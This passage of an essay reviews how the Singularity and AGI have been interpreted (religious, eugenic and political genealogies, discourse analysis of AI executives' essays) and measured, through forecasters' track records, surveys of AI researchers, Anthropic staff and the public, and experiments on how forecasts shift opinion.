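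Some versions predict the end of the world without salvation. CounterPunch's *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026) discusses the English philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that capitalism will build superintelligence by its own momentum and that nothing human will survive. Other versions draw on sources outside the Bible. Oliver Krüger, another scholar of religion, traces the idea of uploading minds partly to Enlightenment faith in endless progress and to the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who pictured evolution converging on a final point.

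In 2012, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues criticized the grounds for believing in the Singularity rather than the idea's ancestry. They placed the Singularity in a class of weighty, unseen events far off in time, like the miracles of Christian doctrine. People can believe in such an event because of a proof-like argument or because of observed evidence. Bringsjord and his colleagues concluded that the case for the Singularity failed as either, which left faith. They called its believers "fideists", people who believe without adequate reasons, but did not claim that the Singularity won't happen.

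Bringsjord's is the only one of these criticisms that new evidence can answer. In 2012, no one had measured AI speeding up AI research. METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. This is ordinary evidence, though it leaves open whether the speed-up will compound. People who believed in the Singularity in 2012 may still have done so for poor reasons, as may those who were sure it would not happen.

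The other religious readings do not settle whether the Singularity will happen, because a belief can resemble a religious one and still be correct. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. Physicists accepted it after 1965, when they detected the radiation it implied, and Lemaître's religion had no bearing on the measurement. The parallels also fit Kurzweil much better than they fit Good, whose argument about machines designing machines contains no chosen people or resurrection.

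Showing why people would believe something whether or not it is true still matters, because it helps us decide how much weight to give their testimony. Suppose we put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 30% and then read a stirring essay about it by the head of an AI company. If company heads would write such essays 90% of the time when AGI is near and 80% of the time when it isn't, the essay should raise our estimate only to about 33%. If a critic proves that they would write it regardless, we have a reason to ignore the essay, and our estimate goes back to 30% rather than falling to zero.

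### Eugenics, the Cold War and power

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want humanity's descendants to spread through the universe and remake it. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to calculate how to do the most good, and longtermists think present decisions should give great weight to people in the far future.

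Gebru and Torres ask why AGI became a dominant goal in AI. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they trace the goal to values that go back to Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their term "second-wave" eugenics as the hope of improving humanity with technologies such as genetic engineering, rather than by controlling who has children, as in the first wave.

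They use genealogy, tracing people, organisations and phrases from one movement to the next, and some of the links are solid. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. The Extropians supplied the word "Singularitarian" and some of the people who spread the term AGI. One of those people, Ben Goertzel, wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), which promises that people who choose to leave biology behind can live indefinitely. In 2002 Nick Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the old eugenic worry that the wrong people have more children, among threats to humanity's future, although he thought the process too slow to matter.

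Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on transhumanism's historical links to eugenics. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a defined use, but nobody has defined what AGI is for, so Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can test whether it is safe. An AI company could answer that it tests for particular dangers, such as help with weapons, whatever the use.

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the acronym TESCREAL works like a conspiracy theory because it treats philosophies that contradict one another as a single plot. They pointed out that transhumanist ideas also have left-wing ancestors, including the British socialist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. Giulio Prisco, a physicist who also defends these ideas, calls his own project the Turing Church, so the religious reading would not embarrass him. Asterisk's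 *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* asks whether the label is informative.

The bundle is a poor guide to what people want governments to do. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to the most powerful AI, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose accelerationism Torres treats as a close relative of the bundle, considers slowing AI down a form of murder. Gebru and Torres could reasonably answer that the two men disagree about tactics but share the goal of a vast, technologically transformed future. However, that shared goal explains the early funding much better than the later funding. Thiel and Tallinn came from this circle, whereas the Microsoft shareholders who paid for most of OpenAI's growth mostly did not.

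The digital-humanities scholar James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, starts instead with the Cold War, when nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation treated thinking as calculation. He then moves through Good, Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's book to the effective altruists who funded AI safety research and took jobs in government. He argues that talk of superintelligence spread because a rich movement gave it money and access. He also argues that this talk lets executives present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians and draws attention away from people such as warehouse workers managed by algorithms.

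Because O'Sullivan wrote an essay rather than a study, he gives no rule for choosing his evidence, and some of it is weak. He credits von Neumann with the idea that machines would improve their own design, but the remark that Ulam recalled in 1958 is about accelerating technology in general, not self-improving machines. O'Sullivan's best example, the OpenAI crisis of November 2023, also counts against his argument. The board dismissed Altman over a lack of candour, staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the affair was about profit and never about saving humanity. If he is right, commercial interest explains the outcome, and the prophecy had little influence on it.

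Other writers trace the idea to other origins. In Hedges's interview *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, the historian Jill Lepore connects the beliefs of today's technology leaders to science fiction and to the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, which wanted engineers to run society. Musk's grandfather was one of its leaders in Canada. Fisher and Severini, as noted earlier, go back to Henry Adams and coal. All of these origins may be real, but an idea this broad has many sources, and a writer who works backwards from the present can choose among them. A better test of the eugenics claim would start with the people whom eugenicists taught and influenced, and count how many took up AGI. Most went into fields such as genetics, demography and family planning.

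The political reading is most persuasive about who gets to speak. In the autumn of 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists took both men at their word because they worked in the industry, and argues that critics should challenge the framing instead of the numbers. The complaint about journalists is fair. But if Hubinger's figure is anywhere near right, it matters far more than the framing, and we can only find out whether it is right by arguing about it.

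The motives are mixed too. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* observes that the people most vocal about the dangers of AGI have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along, which fits the founding histories of DeepMind and OpenAI. Geoffrey Hinton, however, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger, which is hard to explain as an attempt to promote its products. The critics have interests as well. Researchers who study bias or labour conditions compete with researchers who study extinction for the same grants and legislators' time.

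### Reading the texts as sociotechnical imaginaries

A sociotechnical imaginary is a collectively held and institutionally supported vision of a desirable (or feared) future reached through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term in 2009 in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as keeping a dangerous technology under control, while South Korean officials presented the technology as a way to build the nation. The concept is useful for studying AGI because it draws attention to what a vision assumes about who should be in charge.

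In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) applied a narrative reading to critics as well as enthusiasts. They chose one manifesto from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) and the research philosophy that DAIR published in 2022. For each text, they asked what the future society will look like, who wins and loses, which values count, whether AI continues earlier progress or breaks with it, and how far people can still change the outcome.

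In MIRI's text, a superintelligence destroys humanity unless governments build a global "off switch". In Andreessen's, more technology can solve every material problem. In DAIR's, communities run research and have the right to refuse a system. Oldenburg and Papyshev still found all three deterministic. They read DAIR's as assuming that AI will deepen existing inequality unless people radically reorganise research.

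I think "deterministic" is the wrong word for much of this.

A doctor who tells a patient that the disease will be fatal without treatment is making a conditional forecast, and MIRI's call for an off switch makes sense only if people can still use one. The sample is also too small, since one document can't represent a camp. DAIR's document is a code of conduct for researchers, while MIRI's is an argument about a danger, so some of the contrast comes from comparing different kinds of text.

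Barkett controlled for that by choosing two essays of the same kind. Altman published "The Intelligence Age", about 1,000 words long, on his own website on 23 September 2024. Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", which is about ten times as long, on his own website that October. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which examines how wording, framing and omissions support the speaker's position, and looked for rhetorical moves that appear in both essays despite their different styles.

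He found four patterns. First, the writers reject the role of prophet and then take it on. Amodei complains of AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", then forecasts a doubled human lifespan. Second, they make a series of business decisions look like the course of history, as when Altman moves from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age and sums up decades of contested research as "deep learning worked". Third, they admit risks but quickly make them part of the good news. Fourth, they describe a future that nobody can reach without companies like theirs, while hardly mentioning the companies.

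The last two moves are the most convincing, because anyone can check whether the essays mention competitors and revenue. The first is harder to accept. Barkett says that Amodei's hedge doesn't narrow the claims that follow it, as a real hedge would. Yet Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can do, including the speed of experiments and the need for data, and uses them to explain why he expects biology to speed up about tenfold rather than a hundredfold. Barkett treats this as a way of making optimism look calculated. On that reading, cautious and reckless passages both count as evidence of the same strategy, and it is hard to see what Amodei could have written that wouldn't.

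Barkett also lacks a comparison group, as he partly concedes. Mark Zuckerberg's 2021 letter announcing that Facebook would become Meta and build the "metaverse" would be a good one. If it contains the same four moves, they are typical of essays by technology executives, and we can learn little from them about AGI in particular.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) covers much more material, a range of statements and documents from AGI leaders, but does not state how they were selected. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" lasts longer because its promises are so large, vague and distant that nobody can check them. Belsunces Gonçalves sorts the vagueness into nine kinds. Four concern what AGI is, what it will do, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy,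 relations between states, human survival and ethics. Altman, for example, promised enormous abundance and also said that after AGI "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", so investors and nervous legislators can each take the version they prefer.

The argument depends on the premise that AGI is "not technically feasible". If that is granted, every forecast of AGI is fiction by definition, so the analysis can't serve as evidence that AGI is fiction. Belsunces Gonçalves also gets the order of two events wrong, which matters in a paper about how statements produce political attention. He places the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, but the letter came out on 22 March, eight weeks before the testimony.

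Events have since made the premise harder to assume. CounterPunch reports that in May 2026 researchers at the University of California San Diego published what they called the first empirical evidence that a modern AI system can pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation. Later that year Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded that superintelligence was arriving, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Neither result amounts to AGI, and proofs are the kind of easily checked work at which Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to do best. But both results would have surprised a reader who had relied on the critics' 2025 accounts.

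### Dates, scores and revisions

Will Douglas Heaven argued in MIT Technology Review in October 2025 that belief in AGI had come to resemble a conspiracy theory, because its believers think they see a truth that others miss and the idea is flexible enough to survive failed predictions. The comparison is loose, since conspiracy theorists usually claim that powerful people are hiding their plans, whereas AI companies announce theirs. But the point about failed predictions can be tested. Forecasters give dates, let other people score them, and revise them when the evidence changes.

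Singularity writers give dates, though some are vague. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days would end in March 2030 and five thousand in the middle of 2038. O'Sullivan goes further, complaining that human-level AI has been predicted to be five to 20 years away since the middle of the last century, close enough to attract money but too far off for anyone to be held to account. If individual writers did this, their predicted dates would move later as the years passed.

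| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast date | Years ahead at the time | Years ahead in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | by 2000 | 35 | passed |
| Vinge, greater-than-human minds | 1993 | 2030 at the latest | 37 | 4 |
| Kurzweil, human-level machine | 1999 | 2029 | 30 | 3 |
| Legg, 50% chance of AGI | 2011 | 2028 | 17 | 2 |
| Hassabis, beginning of AGI | 2025 | 2030 | 5 | 4 |

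Most of these dates have not moved as time passed. Good's has failed, and so has a date of 2025 that Globaia attributes to Yudkowsky. O'Sullivan's window does appear in larger collections of predictions. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, with no clear difference between experts and amateurs. Both patterns can hold if individuals keep their dates while newcomers keep predicting dates 20 years away.

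Kurzweil has the longest record of predictions to score. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made in the late 1990s for 2009, and counted 127, or 86%, as entirely or essentially correct. Armstrong asked nine volunteers to judge the 2009 predictions from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). They rated a little over 40% true or weakly true, and about as many false or weakly false. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's 2019 predictions, the assessors found more than half simply wrong. In a 2022 comparison of well-known futurists, the software engineer Dan Luu rated Kurzweil's predictions about 7% accurate.

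These scores differ mainly because the predictions are loosely worded and the scorers had to decide what counted. Some predictions clearly failed, such as the forecast that by 2009 people would produce most text by dictating to computers. None of the scorers is ideal. Kurzweil scored his own predictions, and Armstrong published on LessWrong, where many readers already took the Singularity seriously, although he had no obvious reason to be kind to Kurzweil. The percentages also don't account for difficulty, so a forecast that portable computers would spread counts the same as one that required a breakthrough.

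Kurzweil's one prediction with proper terms is a $10,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three human rivals for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and rank as highly as most of its rivals. The San Diego conversations lasted minutes, so they don't settle the bet, but they make Kurzweil's side look much better than it did in 2002.

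The 2045 date has no such terms. Kurzweil predicts that the machine intelligence created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. He assumed that a brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion people perform 10^26. He estimated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second and the world would spend $10^12 a year on computing, a billion times that sum. That gives 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times the human total. We will be able to check the price of computing in 2045, but the step from calculations to intelligence is an assumption. The calculation also doesn't explain why a factor of a billion should mark a break in history when a factor of a thousand doesn't.

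Proponents of the Singularity differ in how readily they revise their predictions. Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 and 2045 for two decades while many of his other predictions failed, which could mean that he was right early or that nothing would change his mind. Company leaders do revise theirs. Hassabis went from about ten years in the autumn of 2024 to three to five years the following January. Belsunces Gonçalves suspects that such shifts follow funding rounds and competition. But OpenAI had also just released a new kind of model that reasoned at length before answering and did much better at mathematics and code, so the revision could also be an honest response to evidence. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of runaway progress, has since had its dates revised, with published reasons. Claims resemble forecasts more the closer they are to next year's models, while the 2045 Singularity still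 resembles a story.

### From a text to a budget

Close reading can establish how a text serves its writer, how it is put together and whose authority it assumes. Barkett can show that two chief executives left their competitors and revenues out of essays about the future of humanity, and any reader can confirm it. To show that this writing affected spending or law, he would also need evidence from outside the essays that someone with a budget or a vote read them, believed them and would otherwise have decided differently. Barkett accepts this limit. He describes his subject as attempts to establish a vision, and he has not measured whether they succeeded.

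The same gap appears when critics read laws. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Oldenburg and Papyshev read the threshold as a sign that officials had absorbed a deterministic view in which more computing means more danger. But officials who had never heard of the Singularity might have written the same rule in the same words, because computing power is one of the few things about a model that anyone can measure before the model exists.

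Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the press or some other route, and suggest interviewing the people involved. Barkett suggests studying how different audiences respond to the essays. Drafts of laws would also help, because they may contain evidence of influence that is missing from the finished law, such as an official citing an essay before changing a clause.

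## Surveys: who expects it, and when

Pollsters can measure how many people share the expectations of a few chief executives, which close reading can't do. They seldom ask about the Singularity by name. Instead they ask about AGI, machines that outdo people at every task, or single achievements such as a Nobel-level discovery, and a small change in wording can shift the predicted date by decades.

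### AI researchers

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is probably the best-known measure of scepticism in the field, but the question was about a method and gave no date. Someone who expected an entirely new technique to produce AGI in 2032 could have answered "very unlikely". The meaning of "current approaches" has also become less clear, because laboratories now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and respondents may have disagreed about whether that counted as current.

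In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the date for a 50% chance was 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and may have caused the 13-year shift.

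Other respondents in 2023 estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116. This is hard to reconcile with the 2047 date for tasks, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

The questionnaire's design may help explain the 69-year gap. Before asking about all occupations, the researchers asked about several particular ones and invited people to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. It is easier to doubt that a machine will replace a surgeon than to doubt a statement about "every task". People who gave the chance of automation for fixed years also tended to imply later dates than those who named the year in which the chance would reach 50%. Most of them had probably never worked out a date before the survey. The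 date for occupations also moved closer between 2022 and 2023, from 2164 to 2116, so the direction of change is more trustworthy than either date.

AI Impacts also asked directly about the intelligence explosion, describing a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and technical progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. A majority of respondents rated the argument "about even", "likely" or "quite likely" to be broadly correct. This is surprising for an idea that Thorstad considers extraordinary, though choosing "about even" for a one-paragraph argument takes little conviction. Forecasters have been asked similar questions only on a small scale. A 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, on how automated AI research would affect the pace of progress, had 18 participants, too few to represent any profession.

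### Professional forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's views between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

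The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Headlines can easily omit the condition that AGI arrives this century. On the same condition, experts gave a 75% chance that it would arrive by 2065. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not at some point between those years. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

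Panelists also predicted when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, rather than when it would exist. An expert who expects AGI in 2035, followed by ten years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2045. The institute chose this form because no referee could settle the matter, but it is easy to misread. According to an update to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the institute had to revise an earlier report after the blogger titotal explained such an error. That error involved a question about whether progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. A panelist who was certain of moderate progress could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, which is different from giving rapid progress a 25% chance.

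The panel also answered a question closer to the Singularity, rating AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity scores 8 on this scale, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, and superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. Experts therefore see about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, yet their answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Many of them must think that AI can transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, or before their colleagues agree that it has.

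Panelists who had answered the scale question nine months earlier raised their answers, experts by 0.20 points and superforecasters by 0.39. The panel also forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert's date for eight-hour tasks, 2030, now looks late. If that length doubled every seven months, METR's estimate of the average pace from 2019 to 2025, it would reach eight hours early in 2027.

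### Anthropic's staff and the American public

The widest measured disagreement is between people who build AI and people who don't. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the two groups' answers to mostly the same questions, asked in August 2026. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its employees. Of the employees, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

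*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives the exact procedure. People saw eight tasks, from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery, and said when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it for that. The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The researchers left those people out of the percentages. Counting them would cut the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. Morning Consult drew its sample from people who had signed up for online surveys, so it missed anyone who doesn't use the internet.

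Anthropic's staff and the public hardly differ on what AI can do today. In both groups about a quarter thought that existing AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. About 90% of staff and 38% of the public expected this of AI in 2027. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought that AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of staff. TecnoAndroid argues that if better access to the technology explained the gap, the two groups would also disagree about what it can do today. The argument is good but not decisive, because employees see successive generations of unreleased models, and a person can learn more about a trend from that than from using the latest model.

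Expectations seem to rise with experience of using AI. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. But people who already expect a lot from AI are also more likely to use it and to apply for a job at Anthropic. Nobody polled the staff before they were hired, so the survey can't show how much working there changed their views. They also have a financial interest in high expectations.

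Anthropic employees' expectations about their own work come closest to predicting an intelligence explosion. The median employee thought that by the end of 2030 AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, which cites Business Insider. If the other 5% still took as long as it does now, development could go at most 20 times faster. That would be a very large change, but well short of an explosion. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of what they now do at work, while only 5% of US workers thought the same about their own jobs. Even so, 95% of the staff expected Anthropic to employ more people within a year, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

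Sacher and colleagues then used an economic model to work out the growth rate each person's answers implied. The median for 2030 was 5.4% a year for the public and 17.1% for staff. At 17.1% an economy doubles in a little over four years, compared with 32 years at last year's American rate of 2.2%. Nobody in either group chose these growth rates, which were derived from answers about time saved and tasks done, and a member of the public whose answers implied 5.4% might well have rejected that figure.

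The public's view can also shift quickly. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, but the implied growth rate barely changed.

### Dates from the general public

In several surveys, the public has given earlier dates than specialists. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, covers a survey of American adults. Sentience Institute, a US group that studies the moral standing of AI, also asked Americans for dates in its 2023 AIMS survey. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) found the Swedish public much more doubtful.

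| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | 2,000 US adults | Chance that machines will do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human, in 10, 20 and 50 years | Median 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038, 88% by 2068 |
| AIMS, 2023 | 1,099 US adults | Years until AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, with no definitions | Medians of 2, 5 and 5 years |
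| Fors Connolly and colleagues, June to October 2024 | 1,026 Swedish adults | Whether AI will lead to computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans and, if so, when | 28.4% said it will, typically in more than 20 years |

Zhang and Dafoe also calculated a single date for the public to compare with the experts'. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three probabilities and averaged the curves, and the average reached 50% in 2026. The same method gave 2061 for AI researchers surveyed in 2016, though for a harder milestone, machines better than all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the definition explained the gap, since a pilot with different wording had also produced early dates. It is now 2026 and machines still can't do most physical jobs, so the experts' forecast looks better so far. That may change, because experts have since moved their own dates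 much earlier.

The AIMS medians are harder to score because the pollsters deliberately left "AGI" undefined, to record what people already understood by it. In 2023 the median forecast was two years, or 2025. Jensen Huang thinks AGI has arrived, which would make that forecast roughly right, but most researchers disagree. Definitions matter just as much among people who forecast regularly. In December 2023, users of the prediction site Metaculus expected a "weak" version of AGI in October 2026 and a stricter one in August 2032.

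Sweden's apparent exception may partly reflect how the questions were asked. Fors Connolly and colleagues first asked whether the event would happen at all, and sought a date only from those who said yes. Zhang and Dafoe asked for probabilities for three future years, a format that probably encourages people to give rising numbers. The Swedish sample was also better than most because the researchers drew 4,046 adults at random, though only a quarter replied. Surprisingly, more respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do all jobs as well as people (28.4%). Perhaps they pictured a machine that was brilliant and dangerous but couldn't do manual work, or perhaps the word "superintelligent" reminded them of films.

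In the United States, too, the public doesn't always give earlier dates than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public's median date for eight-hour software tasks was 2037, seven years after the experts' and nine after the superforecasters'. The public therefore seems to give earlier dates when questions ask about vague or very general milestones, and to do so less or not at all when a question names a specific skill or lets people answer "never".

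People can expect advanced AI soon without looking forward to it. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. According to WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts who work with it*, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public a similar question in 2026, 42% expected a positive effect. Opinion may have improved, but the samples differed, and Pew let people answer that the good and bad would balance, which probably drew many away from "positive". In the AIMS survey, 63% of people supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans.

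### Near dates without action

Survey answers from 2018, taken at face value, mean that the median American thought it slightly more likely than not that machines would outdo people at nearly all paid work within ten years. There is little sign that many people saved more, retrained or voted differently because of it. The simplest explanation is that they didn't mean their answers in the way a forecaster would. An answer of about 50% often means "I have no idea", and poll respondents lose no money if they are wrong, unlike Kurzweil with his $10,000 bet. Those who did mean it also had few ways to act, since one voter can't slow an industry down and it isn't obvious how a lorry driver should prepare for superintelligence.

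People also agree with alarming statements about AI that don't worry them much. In the AIMS survey, 48% were concerned that AI was likely to cause human extinction. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* describes a much larger poll, in which Anthropic asked 51,993 Americans about AI in late 2025. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64%, and rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27%. Even the fear of job loss was less common among people who used AI at work every day (54%) than among those who didn't use it at all (70%).

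Anthropic's employees expect AGI soon, and their jobs involve acting on that expectation every day. The company builds it into hiring plans and safety rules, and a sincere belief held by 1,334 people with large budgets can have more effect than a vague one held by half the country. Experts outside the companies expect AGI later and disagree among themselves. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 25% chance that it arrives after 2065. The expectation that AGI will come soon is therefore not universal, but it isn't limited to people selling AI.

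### What people think others believe

The surveys mostly measure what people believe themselves, but a social fact depends on whether people have to take account of what others believe. A sceptical engineer at Anthropic still has to follow its security rules, while a sceptical member of the American public can ignore the belief, because no majority is organised around it. Even if the share of the public who hold it rose from 39% to 60%, most sceptics could still ignore it unless employers, schools or governments began to plan on it.

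For companies in a race, surveys lack data on what executives think their rivals expect, and polling executives on their own dates would not supply it. Pollsters could easily ask, "What share of your competitors' leaders expect AGI by 2030?", and compare the answers with what those leaders say in private to see whether companies overestimate one another's confidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question is the closest available, but it asks panelists about one another in the distant future, not about rivals now.

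Forecasters appear to revise their dates together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a LessWrong chart of dates given by prominent forecasters, shows them moving earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Everyone on it who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They may all have been responding to the same new models, as good forecasters should, or to each other, and we can't tell which from the dates alone. It would help to know which forecasters moved before seeing anyone else's revision.

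Repeated surveys of people with public power have a similar limit. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected its overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other causes. Officials weren't asked when AGI would arrive, so these changes may have nothing to do with the Singularity. Randomised experiments can isolate a forecast's effect on opinion, and bond prices can test whether investors act on their expectations. The officials' answers are less closely tied to decisions than either, since 57% of them thought they were unlikely to make any AI policy in the next few years.

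## Experiments: what happens when people are told it is near

Researchers can separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the technology by choosing at random who reads the forecast. Surveys can't separate the two. But most experiments on AI forecasts record only what participants say a few minutes after reading one, and few of those participants control a budget.

### A date for transformative AI

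In an article in *The Journal of Politics*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date alone changes people's minds. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast (abstract in UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, 2025). In the forecasts, experts predicted that machines could replace workers in professions from software engineering to nursing (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). Participants then estimated when their own jobs and other people's would be automated, rated their worry about losing work, and said whether they supported policies such as limits on automation.

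People who read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner than people who read nothing. The three groups of readers combined were also more concerned about technological unemployment, but no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Bringing the date closer generally made no difference to concern or policy views. Only the 2060 forecast, on its own, produced a statistically significant rise in worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The result may also be due to chance, since one group can pass the test for statistical significance and another narrowly miss it without the two differing much.

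The experiment rules out a large reaction better than a small one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. For a policy that half the public supports, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect a change in support of about eight percentage points, but could easily miss a change of four or five, which is enough to decide many elections.

People may also have learned little from the forecasts. In Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2018 survey, the typical American already thought widespread automation by 2028 slightly more likely than not. By March 2024 everyone in the experiment, including the group that read no forecast, had lived through more than a year of headlines about ChatGPT. If those headlines had already changed people's minds, one more forecast would have little effect, and the experiment would understate the effect of earlier forecasts.

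### Extinction stories and present harms

Critics such as the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that talk of human extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already does, and that this suits technology companies. James O'Sullivan's complaint about the neglect of warehouse workers is similar. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the claim about attention, which it calls the "distraction hypothesis", in three experiments with 10,800 people.

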